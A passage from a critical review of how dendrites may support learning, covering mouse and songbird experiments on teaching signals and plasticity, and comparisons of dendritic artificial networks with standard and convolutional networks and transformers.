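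In both sets, dendritic events were relatively large when the stripes moved in the direction that set's own activity pushed them. Ordinary input that made the cells fire could also produce this pattern, without teaching them anything. The pattern remained when the team looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods, which makes this explanation less likely. The signs also predicted how the cells' activity changed during training. But Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals guide changes in synapses and how far they are part of ongoing computation.

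In a second group of mice, the researchers used light to activate NDNF interneurons, inhibitory cells in the outermost layer of the cortex that suppress apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn. Their success rate in the later sessions was 56 percent, not significantly above chance. The team had recalibrated the target with the light on, so the quieter neurons alone had not made the task impossible.

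Besides removing a teaching signal, the inhibition cut the frequency of events at the soma almost fivefold. Cells that are active so rarely have fewer opportunities to change their synapses, and they give the mouse less feedback about what works. The experiment shows that learning this task requires apical dendrites, or the activity they support, to be free from strong inhibition, but it does not show that the teaching signal is the part that matters.

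Mark Harnett, who led the study, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from broadcast chemicals such as dopamine works but is inefficient. However, the experiment did not compare broadcast signals with individual ones. The mice were also not especially quick learners. They took about a week to master a display with one moving part, but they first had to discover which few of the millions of neurons in their brains controlled it.

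### Inhibiting dendrites without erasing what a mouse knows

A 2026 *Science* study from Matthew Larkum's group deals with part of this problem. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain* (2026), Eduardo Maristany de las Casas and colleagues trained mice on two rules. Under the harder rule, the mouse had to lick on the side where the experimenters stimulated its whiskers. Under the easier one, it always had to lick on the left. The team imaged neurons in the frontal motor cortex while the mice switched between the rules.

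In the preprint *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning*, researchers activated the same class of interneuron as Francioni and colleagues. The abstract reports that this impaired relearning but did not affect behaviour the mice had already learned. If the inhibition had disabled the whole area, the learned behaviour would probably have suffered too, unless other areas had taken it over. The result is therefore better evidence that learning in particular depends on apical dendrites.

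Even so, the inhibition also reduced burst firing, which changed the cells' output to the rest of the brain. Changes in the dendrites were necessary when the mice had to go back to the harder rule, but not when they switched to the easier one. The university cautions that the findings may not extend to other brain regions or to more realistic learning.

### A signal after a corrected mistake

In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) looked for teaching signals in a more natural skill. Their mice had learned to lick one of two spouts, depending on a tone. The team then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left spout partly blocked the tongue's old path to the right one. Licks meant for the right spout that hit the left one rose from 6 to 42 percent of right-cued trials.

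After 54 percent of these misses, the mouse aimed a second lick at the correct spout. After the rest, it gave up or licked in the wrong direction again. The tone, the first lick and the initial failure were the same in both cases, so a signal that only registered the error should have appeared in both. The apical tufts of layer 5 cells were strongly active only when the mouse corrected itself. On a normalized scale, the tuft activity that distinguished misses from successes was 0.76 after a corrected miss and 0.12 after an uncorrected one. The somata showed almost no activity after a corrected miss (0.07) and were most active after successes.

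The tuft signal peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick usually touched a spout, which is too late to have caused the correction. Scheib and colleagues think the signal more likely acts after the movement, for example by changing synapses. They also found that during learning, task-related responses shrank by about 18 percent in the tufts and grew by about 12 percent in the somata. This is some evidence against any theory that predicts a neuron's compartments will become more alike with training, although such theories are not always about the tuft.

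The study shows that tufts carry distinctive activity during learning, but the researchers did not manipulate the dendrites, so it does not show that learning needs this activity. They say the signal may reflect some computation other than teaching. They also imaged tufts and somata on alternate days and could not match each tuft to its own soma. One reviewer for eLife, which published the study, called the work "largely observational". In both this task and the one used by Francioni and colleagues, apical activity depended on how performance was changing, and not only on the size of the error. The simplest backpropagation-like models would not predict this.

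### Different rules in different parts of a cell

A teaching signal is useful only if synapses respond to it. To find out which kinds of activity predict that a synapse will strengthen in a living animal, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama repeatedly imaged individual synapses on layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. The abstract of their 2025 paper in *Science* appears on the Carboncopies Foundation's page *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025). It reports that synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, while those on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired.

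When the team then blocked the cells' own spikes, basal synapses strengthened less, while apical synapses were unaffected. This is causal evidence that basal plasticity depends on somatic spikes in a way that apical plasticity does not. Other experiments also show that compartments can learn separately. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) found that when mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it grew in the tuft dendrites of neurons in the auditory cortex but not in the basal dendrites.

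Komiyama says in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the discovery fundamentally changes how neuroscientists understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. That seems too strong, because neither rule, as the abstract describes it, includes information about whether the behaviour improved. A synapse that follows either rule can contribute to credit assignment only if something else activates the right neighbours or makes the cell fire at the right times. The apical inputs might carry a signal that does this, but the study does not identify one. It also does not show that a mouse with only one rule would learn less well. According to UC San Diego, the researchers are now trying to find out how neurons benefit from using several rules.

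The information that reaches the tuft may also be less specific than a reward or an error. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, mice learned to tell apart two directions of whisker movement, only one of which led to a reward. The tufts of layer 5 cells became more selective for both directions equally, which did not happen after repeated exposure without reinforcement. Reward evidently mattered, but the tufts became better at distinguishing the two directions without favoring the rewarded one.

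### Assigning credit with one broadcast signal

Brains may be able to assign credit without giving each neuron its own teaching signal. In *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a theory that young zebra finches perfect their song through a form of trial and error.

1. One set of axons is active at a particular moment in the song and so acts as a clock. Another set adds random variations, such as a slightly different pitch.
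2. Both sets contact the same neurons in the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in learning from reward. If a clock synapse and a variation signal are active at nearly the same time, the clock synapse keeps a temporary chemical tag.
3. If the song came out better than expected, dopamine spreads through the area. It strengthens only the tagged synapses.
4. The next time the bird reaches that moment in the song, the strengthened synapse promotes the variation that worked.

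Every cell receives the same dopamine signal, but each synapse's tag limits where the signal has an effect. The theory predicts that clock axons should contact spines, which keep their chemistry separate from the rest of the dendrite, and that variation axons should contact the dendritic shaft, from which voltage spreads easily into many spines. Kornfeld and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct brain tissue from two adult birds. In the larger sample, 79 percent of the contact area between clock axons and these neurons was on spines, compared with 47 percent for variation axons. The difference is clear, but nearly half of the variation axons' contact area was on spines, which are less suitable for them under the theory.

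In a simulation of one such neuron, a single variation synapse on the shaft was enough for learning. With the variation input on the spines instead, the neuron needed at least four synapses. This compares dendritic learning with an alternative, but both versions have dendrites and differ only in where the synapses sit. The anatomical evidence also comes from birds that had finished learning, so it shows wiring that would suit the theory but doesn't show the learning process.

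### Separate branches for separate tasks

Separate branches could also protect old memories from new ones, if a synapse changes only when its own branch spikes. Suppose task A needs an input's synapse to be strong and task B needs it to be weak. If the input has only one synapse, training on B weakens the synapse that A needs. If the input has a synapse on each of two branches, and only the second branch spikes during task B, training on B weakens only the second synapse.

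*Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic Rewiring* summarizes a 2015 mouse study by Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan, which found that different motor tasks produced dendritic spikes on different tuft branches of layer 5 cells in the motor cortex. They also found that this separation was necessary to stop training on one task from damaging a task the mice had learned earlier. The study is the most direct evidence that dendrites help animals avoid catastrophic forgetting, at least for these motor skills. It does not show that separating tasks by branch protects memories better than other methods would, such as storing each task in different neurons.

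*Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters* models one way the separation could arise without anything assigning tasks to branches. In the model, synapses come and go at random, and their survival depends partly on dendritic spikes. Inputs that are often active together end up clustered on one branch because together they can make it spike, and a different group ends up on a different branch. The clusters survive while the neuron learns new patterns.

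### Shared branches for linked memories

Other memories share branches, with the opposite effect. In *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues, 2025), mice explored two unfamiliar enclosures. A mouse that later received a shock in one enclosure also became afraid in the other if the two visits had been five hours apart, but not if they had been a week apart.

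The team first examined whole neurons. In freely moving mice, the populations active in two enclosures overlapped more when the visits were five hours apart than when they were seven days apart. To test whether this overlap could cause mice to link the two places, the researchers genetically tagged the neurons that were active in enclosure A, reactivated them with light the next day, and let the mice explore enclosure B the day after that. These mice linked the two enclosures, which mice do not normally do when the visits are two days apart. Reactivating a random set of neurons did not produce the link.

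The researchers then imaged the apical dendrites to find where in each cell the two memories were stored. The results suggested that the second memory went preferentially to the same branches as the first, rather than to different or randomly chosen ones. The same stretches of dendrite were more likely to be active in both enclosures when the visits were five hours apart, and new clusters of spines also appeared on the same stretches after each visit. The reactivation of dendrites required NMDA receptors.

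The team attributes this to a branch staying easier to excite for a while after it has been active. Suppose that a branch normally needs four active synapses to spike, but only three in the hours after the mouse has explored enclosure A. If enclosure B then activates three synapses on this branch and three on another that was not active during A, only the first branch spikes. Its synapses strengthen, so a branch that already helps to represent A now helps to represent B too. If the mouse explores B a week later instead, both branches need four synapses again, and B is no more likely to be represented on the branch that A used.

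However, overlap between dendrites could be a by-product of overlap between neurons. If the same cell fires in both enclosures, the spikes that travel back into its dendrites will activate many of the same branches. Sehgal and colleagues found that reactivating the dendrites that had been active in the first enclosure was enough to link the two memories. Dendritic activity can therefore produce the link, although memories may also be linked in other ways.

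A learner has to apply old knowledge to related situations without letting unrelated lessons interfere, so it needs both the links that form when memories share a branch and the protection that separate branches provide. Linking also has a drawback, because the mouse comes to fear a harmless place. The two studies used different brain areas and different kinds of memory, so they do not show what normally determines whether a new memory goes to an occupied branch or an unused one. The time between experiences matters for memories of enclosures, but a useful rule would also have to depend on whether the experiences are related.

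### Hot spots where spines come and go

New learning can also remove old synapses. In *Dendritic turnover zones support switching between rules without expanding the cortical engram*, Pandi, Chavlis and colleagues (2026) trained mice to follow one rule and then replace it with another, while imaging spines on apical tufts in the secondary motor cortex. Under the first rule, a sound indicated where the mouse would find its reward. Under the second, the mouse had to ignore the sound and follow a light, as senior author Yiota Poirazi explained to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre.

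Switching rules made spines appear and disappear faster. These changes, and the clustering of new spines, were concentrated in certain stretches of dendrite that remained hot spots over time. Existing spines tended to disappear early in the switch. The team only observed these spine changes, but it also inactivated the whole secondary motor cortex, which impaired switching but not learning or maintaining a rule under control conditions. Switching therefore requires the secondary motor cortex, but the inactivation would have had the same effect whether or not the dendritic hot spots were important.

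The rest of the argument comes from a model, which predicted that most of the lost synapses would be ones that had encoded the old rule. When the researchers prevented the model from reusing the same dendritic compartments, it needed more neurons to represent the rules. This is an argument that reuse is efficient, and as in the songbird study, both sides of the comparison had dendrites.

In hot spots, the new rule apparently takes over space from the old one, so they do not protect old knowledge the way separate branches do. Poirazi considers this sensible when the old association is no longer true, and notes that other kinds of learning do not require forgetting. The model also predicts that the dendrites keep some trace of the old rule after it disappears from the soma's activity, much as some distant CA3 dendrites kept an old spatial pattern after a reward had moved. Such a trace could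 make the old rule quicker to relearn. Poirazi's team has not yet tested this by switching the mice back to the first rule, which would also show whether the rules then move to separate branches.

Maristany and colleagues did switch their mice back. Clusters of spines had formed while the mice learned the harder rule and broken up once they were following the easier one, and returning to the harder rule again required changes in the dendrites. That looks more like rebuilding a memory than preserving it, although some less visible trace may have survived. According to *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, earlier work in the frontal association cortex found that learning to fear something eliminated spines, while learning that the danger had passed created new ones right beside where spines had been lost.

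### One plateau, one place field

The strongest case for fast learning through dendrites comes from place cells in CA1. Most laboratory methods for strengthening a synapse need many repetitions. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (Piette, Gervasi and Venance, 2023) describes a standard version in which experimenters activate the cells on either side of the synapse within a few hundredths of a second of each other, 100 to 150 times. If learning required such close timing and so many repetitions, an animal would learn little from finding food seconds after turning a corner.

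In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues described a much faster process, behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, which can give a silent hippocampal cell a place field after a single event. Galloni and colleagues later tried this rule in their network. As a mouse runs along a track, different inputs from CA3 become active at different places. If a calcium plateau then arises in the CA1 cell's apical dendrites, the inputs that were active within a few seconds of it grow stronger and make the cell fire the next time the mouse passes. As *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* explains, the plateau strengthens synapses only if they are active during it or shortly before, and input from the entorhinal cortex supplies the signal that triggers it.

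Given this timing, faster running should produce wider place fields, and the cell should begin to fire before the mouse reaches the spot where the plateau occurred. Suppose that inputs remain eligible for strengthening for two seconds before a plateau. If the mouse is running at 10 centimetres per second, the affected inputs represent the last 20 centimetres of track. At 30 centimetres per second, they represent the last 60.

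*Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports these signs in mice that were learning. Previously silent cells acquired place fields within one lap, with almost no earlier activity at the same location, and the width of each new field depended on the mouse's speed during that lap. This is good evidence that the process occurs naturally during learning, not only when experimenters induce it.

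Researchers can also create place fields deliberately. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single CA1 cells whenever a mouse was at a chosen place in a virtual environment. The cells then represented that place stably, and their inputs from the neighbouring areas CA2 and CA3 had become stronger. According to Regele-Blasco and Palmer (2024), in *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, activity in those inputs was necessary for the new place fields to form.

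These experiments show that strong, prolonged depolarization of a CA1 cell is enough to create a place field. They are weaker evidence that the depolarization has to come from a dendrite. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes experiments in which researchers injected a strong current into the soma to induce something like a plateau. Dendrites produce the plateau under natural conditions, but the synapses seem able to respond to a signal that begins elsewhere.

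Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found that this plasticity was severely impaired in mice with a mutation in CaMKII, an enzyme that stays active for some time after calcium enters a synapse. CaMKII is also central to other forms of plasticity, so the result helps to identify the mechanism but again does not show that the dendritic plateau is indispensable.

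### Learning in one trial, and losing in one trial

A second plateau can change a place field that already exists. If it happens close to the first field, the field moves to the new location. If it happens far enough away, the cell gains an additional field and keeps the first. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* traced this to the current strength of each synapse. A plateau strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, so it can erase what an earlier plateau stored nearby. The same mechanism therefore lets a cell learn or forget in one trial, which is useful if the world has changed but offers no general protection for old memories.

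One-trial learning by a cell is also different from one-trial learning by an animal. In the mice that learned the track, new place fields appeared after an average of about 23 laps. Each cell changed suddenly, but by then the mouse had considerable experience of its surroundings. Nor does a new place field prove that the mouse can do something new. Piette and colleagues describe demonstrating a causal link between synaptic change and learned behaviour as a grail of the field. Only a few studies have made a learned behaviour appear and disappear by strengthening and weakening synapses, and they used conventional laboratory stimulation rather than naturally occurring forms of plasticity.

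Much of the speed depends on the CA1 cell's inputs from CA3, which are already tuned to places before the plateau occurs, so the cell only has to select from an existing map. A point neuron with inputs like these can learn just as fast. Suppose it has five inputs, each active at a different one of five places, and all its weights are zero. A single update, Δw = ηx with a learning rate η of 1, performed while the animal is at the third place, sets the third weight to 1 and leaves the others at zero. The neuron then responds only at the third place.

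The plateau adds two abilities to this simple update, since it can determine when learning happens even in a cell that has not been firing, and it can change synapses that were active seconds earlier. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, reproduced the main findings with a simple mathematical model of both abilities. Each active synapse leaves two fading traces, one for strengthening and one for weakening, and an instructive signal converts them into a lasting change. In a brain, the dendritic plateau supplies that signal. A program could store the same traces for the inputs of a point neuron and let any other variable trigger the change, so dendrites are not the only way to learn this quickly.

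## Artificial networks with dendrites: accuracy, size and data

No animal experiment has included a learner without dendrites, but artificial networks make that comparison easy. A designer can train one network with branches and one without on the same data. If the designer uses backpropagation, every branch gets its exact error, so any benefit of the branches comes from the network's shape and not from how it obtains a teaching signal.

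### Chavlis and Poirazi's dendritic networks

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Chavlis and Poirazi built image classifiers with a layer of dendrites, a layer of somata and an output layer. Each network is a large set of two-stage neurons. In the basic design, each dendrite receives 16 inputs and connects to a single soma. The dendrites have no spikes or learning rules of their own, and backpropagation trains all the weights.

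The researchers tried four ways of connecting the dendrites to the image:

- **Random:** each dendrite receives 16 pixels from anywhere in the image.
- **Local:** each dendrite receives 16 pixels from a small patch at a random location.
- **Clustered:** each dendrite receives a small patch, and dendrites on the same soma have patches near each other.
- **Full:** each dendrite receives the whole image.

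For comparison, they trained a plain network with the same number of layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The table gives the percentage of test images each design classified correctly in its best configuration.

| Network | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Letters and digits (EMNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
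| Dendritic, random | 98.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 82.7 | 52.5 |
| Dendritic, local | 98.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 57.0 |
| Dendritic, clustered | 98.6 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 57.0 |
| Dendritic, full | 98.5 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 60.1 |
| Plain | 98.0 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 83.4 | 49.1 |

On the first four datasets, the best dendritic network beat the plain one by a point or less, and on the Japanese characters three of the four dendritic designs did worse than the plain network. Picking the best of four designs also favors the dendritic networks, because it gives them more chances to score higher. The difference was large only on the photographs, where the three strongest dendritic designs beat the plain network by 8 to 11 points.

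The stronger result is that dendritic networks with restricted inputs matched the plain network's best accuracy with between a tenth and a thousandth as many weights. To see where the reduction comes from, suppose a small network has 32 somata with 8 dendrites each and sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten categories.

| Weights | Dendritic network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Image to first hidden layer | 256 · 16 = 4,096 | 784 · 256 = 200,704 |
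| First to second hidden layer | 256 | 256 · 32 = 8,192 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 32 · 10 = 320 | 32 · 10 = 320 |
| Biases | 298 | 298 |
| Total | 4,970 | 209,514 |

The dendritic network has about 1/42 as many weights. Limiting each dendrite to 16 pixels accounts for 96 percent of the saving, and connecting each dendrite to a single soma accounts for the other 4 percent. The most accurate design, which scored 60 percent on the photographs, is not the smallest, because its dendrites receive the whole image and it therefore lacks the larger saving.

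The reduction in weights also depends on how performance is measured. On the clothing images, the plain network was most accurate with hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units (about 2.7 million weights). It had its lowest test loss, a measure that also penalizes confident mistakes, with layers of 512 and 256 units (about 0.5 million weights). Accuracy changes slowly near its peak, so a plain network that is only slightly less accurate may be much smaller.

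Test loss also shows that the plain networks overfitted, learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. On the photographs, the plain network had a loss of 2.05, compared with 1.27 to 1.46 for the dendritic networks. A network that gave all ten categories equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. The plain network was right nearly half the time, but its loss was only slightly lower than this because it often gave a wrong category high probability.

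### Sampling, sparsity and the choice of baseline

Chavlis and Poirazi tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the plain network, including dropout, which switches off random units during training, and stopping the training early. These helped, but the dendritic networks still overfitted less.

The researchers then tested the two features of their design separately. Plain networks became more efficient when their first layer received the same restricted inputs as the dendrites, though the dendritic networks kept an advantage. Networks with sparse random connections came even closer to the dendritic networks. When these also had the same input sampling, leaving only the wiring between the hidden layers different, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Part of the original gain therefore comes from restricted sampling, part from having few connections in general, and a smaller part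 from the tree structure.

Chavlis and Poirazi accept that some sparse networks perform about as well as theirs. They reply that there are so many possible sparse networks that it is useful to know one that works without having to search for it. This is a reasonable argument for using dendrites as a source of design ideas, but it is a weaker claim than saying that networks with dendrites can do something other networks cannot.

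Many of these comparisons use an efficiency score, which divides accuracy by a factor that grows with the number of weights and training passes. Suppose two networks both classify 98 percent of images correctly, and the product of weights and passes is 10⁵ for the first and 10⁷ for the second. The first scores 98 and the second scores 98 · 5/7 = 70. A network can therefore score higher without being more accurate. The score also doesn't measure energy use, although the announcement from FORTH, Poirazi's institute, is titled *A new, brain-inspired AI technology boosts efficiency and reduces energy consumption*. Chavlis and Poirazi acknowledge that training their networks takes extra arithmetic, because standard software has to reset the missing connections to zero after every step.

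The efficiency score matters most in the tests with noisy images, where it fell more slowly for the dendritic networks than for the plain network. But Safaai and colleagues measured accuracy directly, in networks trained on clean photographs, and found that point neurons were substantially more accurate than dendritic trees under strong noise when both had the same number of synaptic contacts. One likely reason is that a unit that averages more inputs cancels more of their independent noise. When the team spread a neuron's 6,000 contacts over 2 compartments instead of 120, so that each received more inputs, accuracy under strong noise rose by 13.9 points in networks with shunting inhibition.

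Safaai and colleagues also tested the tree's shape by arranging 120 dendritic compartments in one, two, three or four levels, with the same numbers of contacts and trainable parameters. Extra levels did not improve accuracy on clean images, but taking each branch's inputs from a local patch did. Depth did help in Jones and colleagues' signal-sorting task, where flat trees only matched fully connected networks of the same size. But when the researchers chose the connections at random and kept them fixed, even the deep trees' accuracy fell towards chance. The value of a tree therefore depends on the task and on whether training can choose the connections.

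The results on photographs also show that the plain baseline is weak. The best dendritic network reached 60 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed 90 percent more than a decade ago. Chavlis and Poirazi chose simple networks to isolate the effect of dendrites, and suggest replacing the fully connected layers inside larger systems with dendritic layers. Their work shows that dendritic structure improves a poor image classifier, but leaves open whether it would improve a good one.

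### Counterparts in deep learning

A convolutional network has something much like local dendrites. Each unit receives a small patch of the image, but all units of one type use the same weights. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) compares the number of parameters in two kinds of first layer. For these photographs, a fully connected layer with 512 units has (3,072 + 1) · 512 = 1,573,376 parameters. A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, has (27 + 1) · 64 = 1,792.

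Sharing weights also lets a network learn more from each example. An edge can appear anywhere in a photograph, and a filter that moves across all 32 by 32 positions gets up to 1,024 chances to learn about edges from one image. A local dendrite has its own weights and learns only from its own patch. Chavlis and Poirazi note that their local design resembles a locally connected network, which is a convolutional network without weight sharing. A brain cannot easily copy weights from one place to another, so convolutional networks have the advantage in this respect.

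Several other dendritic features have counterparts too.

| Dendritic feature | Counterpart in deep learning | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each branch receives a small part of the input | Locally connected and convolutional layers | Convolution reuses its weights across the image |
| Each branch connects to one soma | Sparse networks | Training or chance, not a fixed tree, usually decides which connections remain |
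| Several branches share one output | Maxout units and pooling | A maxout unit outputs its largest sum, while a soma typically adds its branches |
| One input controls the effect of another | Gates in recurrent networks | Gates multiply signals without modelling a branch |

A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs only the largest:

h = max(w₁·x + b₁, w₂·x + b₂, …)

With two sums, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the unit outputs the absolute difference between its two inputs. When each input is 0 or 1, this is exclusive-or, so a unit already familiar in deep learning can compute the function that drew attention to the human dendrite.

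In *Memory-DD*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a dendrite-inspired unit for data that unfold over time. It works mainly by gating, multiplying each element of its stored memory by a signal computed from the current input. Over 18 classification datasets it averaged 89.4 percent accuracy, about four points more than an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. On nine prediction tasks it matched the LSTM with half the parameters. But LSTMs also use multiplicative gates, so the result may come more from a simpler arrangement of gates than from anything specific to dendrites.

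Studying biology can still lead to improvements that engineers have missed. A larger dendritic tree has room for more synapses but leaks more current, so each synapse has less effect on the soma. *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks* (Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz, 2021) turns this into a rule that divides each weight by the number of inputs to its unit. A unit with 200 inputs then responds half as strongly to a given change in one weight as a unit with 100. The rule made sparse networks learn faster and reach higher final accuracy, including when the sparse layer followed a convolutional one. Any network of point neurons can use it.

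### Equal numbers of weights on ImageNet

In a much larger experiment, Wu, Zhao and colleagues, including Poirazi, tested whether the nonlinear branches themselves improve learning (*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, 2026). They replaced each ordinary unit in ResNet-18, a well-known convolutional network, with a neuron that adds up the outputs of K nonlinear branches. They then trained the network on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

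Adding branches multiplies the number of weights, so the researchers reduced the number of neurons to compensate. A layer of D point neurons that receives input from D others has D² weights. With K branches per neuron, it has K · D², so each layer has to shrink to D/√K neurons to keep the total at D². For example, eight point neurons with eight inputs each have 64 weights, as do four neurons with four branches each and four inputs per branch (4 · 4 · 4).

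With equal numbers of weights, the two kinds of network reached similar accuracy on both training and test images. At the standard network size, this held when the dendritic network had 16 branches per neuron and a quarter as many neurons. It also held for networks with 4 and 16 times as many weights, and for networks from which the researchers had removed 85 percent of the connections. Wu and colleagues report similar results from further tests, including one in which they put dendritic layers into a speech recognizer based on the transformer, the design behind most language models.

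This result undermines the older idea that nonlinear branches let a network learn more with the same number of weights. Wu and colleagues think the gains in earlier studies probably came from sparse connections and from small units that duplicate each other less. They regard Chavlis and Poirazi's network as a complementary case, in which the benefits come from architecture and input sampling. The two studies are compatible because restricting inputs can remove wasteful weights even if nonlinear branches add no capacity.

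Wu and colleagues argue that branches help mainly by reducing communication. A neuron with 16 branches combines their results locally and sends one number, whereas 16 point neurons would send 16. This can save a lot of energy because moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. They cite an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

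In the small example above, the dendritic layer can take less memory than the point-neuron layer to store the activities that backpropagation needs during training. At 16 bits per number, the dendritic layer's 16 branch values and 4 outputs take 320 bits, while the point-neuron layer's 8 outputs take 128. But if each branch keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, backpropagation needs only one bit per branch, to record whether it was active. The dendritic layer's total then falls to 16 + 4 · 16 = 80 bits.

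The estimates for specialized chips assume a simplified grid of processors and count only the distance that signals travel. Wu and colleagues also report experiments on graphics processors that support the predicted reduction in memory access, so some of the efficiency gain may be available on ordinary AI hardware. This advantage would make a given network more efficient to run but not better at learning.

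### Dendrites without ordinary backpropagation

Branches may matter more when the learning method is weaker. *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (Kubo, 2026) uses equilibrium propagation, a learning method that avoids a separate backward calculation of errors. The network settles into a stable state in response to an image. A weak signal then nudges the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. In the version Kubo used, another weak signal nudges the output away from the correct answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two nudged states.

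Kubo gave each hidden neuron eight branches for input from below and two for feedback from above, and compared this network with one without dendrites. Both had one hidden layer of 256 neurons for handwritten digits and two such layers for the harder datasets. The two networks were about equally accurate on the digits. On Japanese characters, the dendritic network scored 90.0 percent and the one without dendrites 88.5, while a dendritic network trained by a form of backpropagation scored 91.9. Kubo also reports a gain on clothing images, where the dendritic network scored 88.5 percent.

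Kubo gave the two networks the same number of hidden neurons but not the same number of weights. If each of the eight branches contacts half of the layer below, a dendritic neuron has four times as many feedforward weights as an ordinary one, not counting its feedback branches. The two networks also used different learning rates on the harder datasets. The small gain could therefore come from extra weights or better tuning. The dendritic networks also generally learned more slowly, needing more passes through the training images to reach their best accuracy.

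### Learning from examples in the input

Language models can often work out a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (Shen, Wu and Chen, 2026) tests whether a spiking network can do this on a simple mathematical task. The network receives pairs of inputs and answers, where each answer is a weighted sum of the inputs with hidden weights, and must predict the answer to a new input. It usually receives twice as many examples as there are hidden weights.

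In their model, the voltages of an apical dendrite hold the current estimate of the hidden weights. In simplified form, each example changes the estimate u by

u ← αu + γ(y − ŷ)x

where x is the input, y is the correct answer and ŷ is the network's prediction. The constant α controls how slowly the estimate fades, and γ is the learning rate. This is the delta rule with a slow leak, but it changes voltages instead of synapses.

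Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and 1, α is 1, γ is 0.5 and the estimate starts at (0, 0). The input (1, 0) has the answer 2, so the error is 2 and the estimate becomes (1, 0). The input (0, 1) has the answer 1, which moves the estimate to (1, 0.5). When (1, 0) appears again, the error is 1 and the estimate becomes (1.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, 1), the network predicts 2, while the correct answer is 3. More examples bring the prediction closer to 3.

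Shen and colleagues compared this model, which has about 0.75 million parameters, with a transformer that has 1 million. The table shows R² after the longer of two training schedules. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average answer.

| Hidden weights | Dendritic network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
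| 25 | 0.809 | 0.991 |
| 30 | 0.807 | 0.386 |
| 40 | 0.787 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.649 | 0.008 |

The transformer was far better on the smaller problems. With 10 hidden weights, it scored 0.996, compared with 0.807 for the dendritic network. With 30, its average combines six training runs with very different results. Two scored about 0.98, one scored 0.32 and three failed almost completely. Shen and colleagues attribute the transformer's failure on the largest problems to its architecture, since five times as much training did not help. But the two successful runs show that the architecture can represent a good solution with 30 hidden weights, even though training often fails to find it. A larger transformer or a different training method might also succeed with 40, but the researchers compared only models with 0.6 to 1.3 million parameters.

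The comparison is also uneven because the dendritic network has a built-in learning rule that suits this task exactly, while the transformer had to discover one. When the answers came from a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, a two-layer version of the dendritic model scored 0.568, about the same as a spiking transformer at 0.582. Dendrites alone were not enough. The design from *Avoiding Catastrophe*, in which context signals select dendritic segments to reduce forgetting, scored only 0.06 on the original task with 20 hidden weights.

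A non-spiking version of Shen and colleagues' model did slightly better than the spiking one, and any program can run the delta rule, which dates from 1960. The study shows that a dendrite could, in principle, learn within a single episode while its synapses stay fixed, which is an interesting hypothesis about brains. But the transformer learned in context more accurately wherever its training succeeded, so the study does not show that transformers lack an ability they need.

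### How much data the networks need

Shen and colleagues also measured how performance grows with the number of examples. With 20 hidden weights, the dendritic network's R² was 0.36 after 5 examples, 0.57 after 10, 0.81 after 20 and 0.94 after 40. The 0.94 figure excludes one of five training runs, which failed, and elsewhere the paper reports 0.805 for what appears to be the same condition. The paper has no matching curve for the transformer, so it does not show which network needs fewer examples. The dendritic network was also trained extensively before the test. The longer training schedule used 3.2 million sequences (50,000 batches of 64).

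A direct test of sample efficiency in image classification would train matched networks on, for example, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images and compare how many images each network needed to reach a given accuracy. The main results of Chavlis and Poirazi, Wu and colleagues, and Kubo all come from full training sets, so they show how well dendritic networks perform with plenty of labelled images but don't establish how few the networks need.

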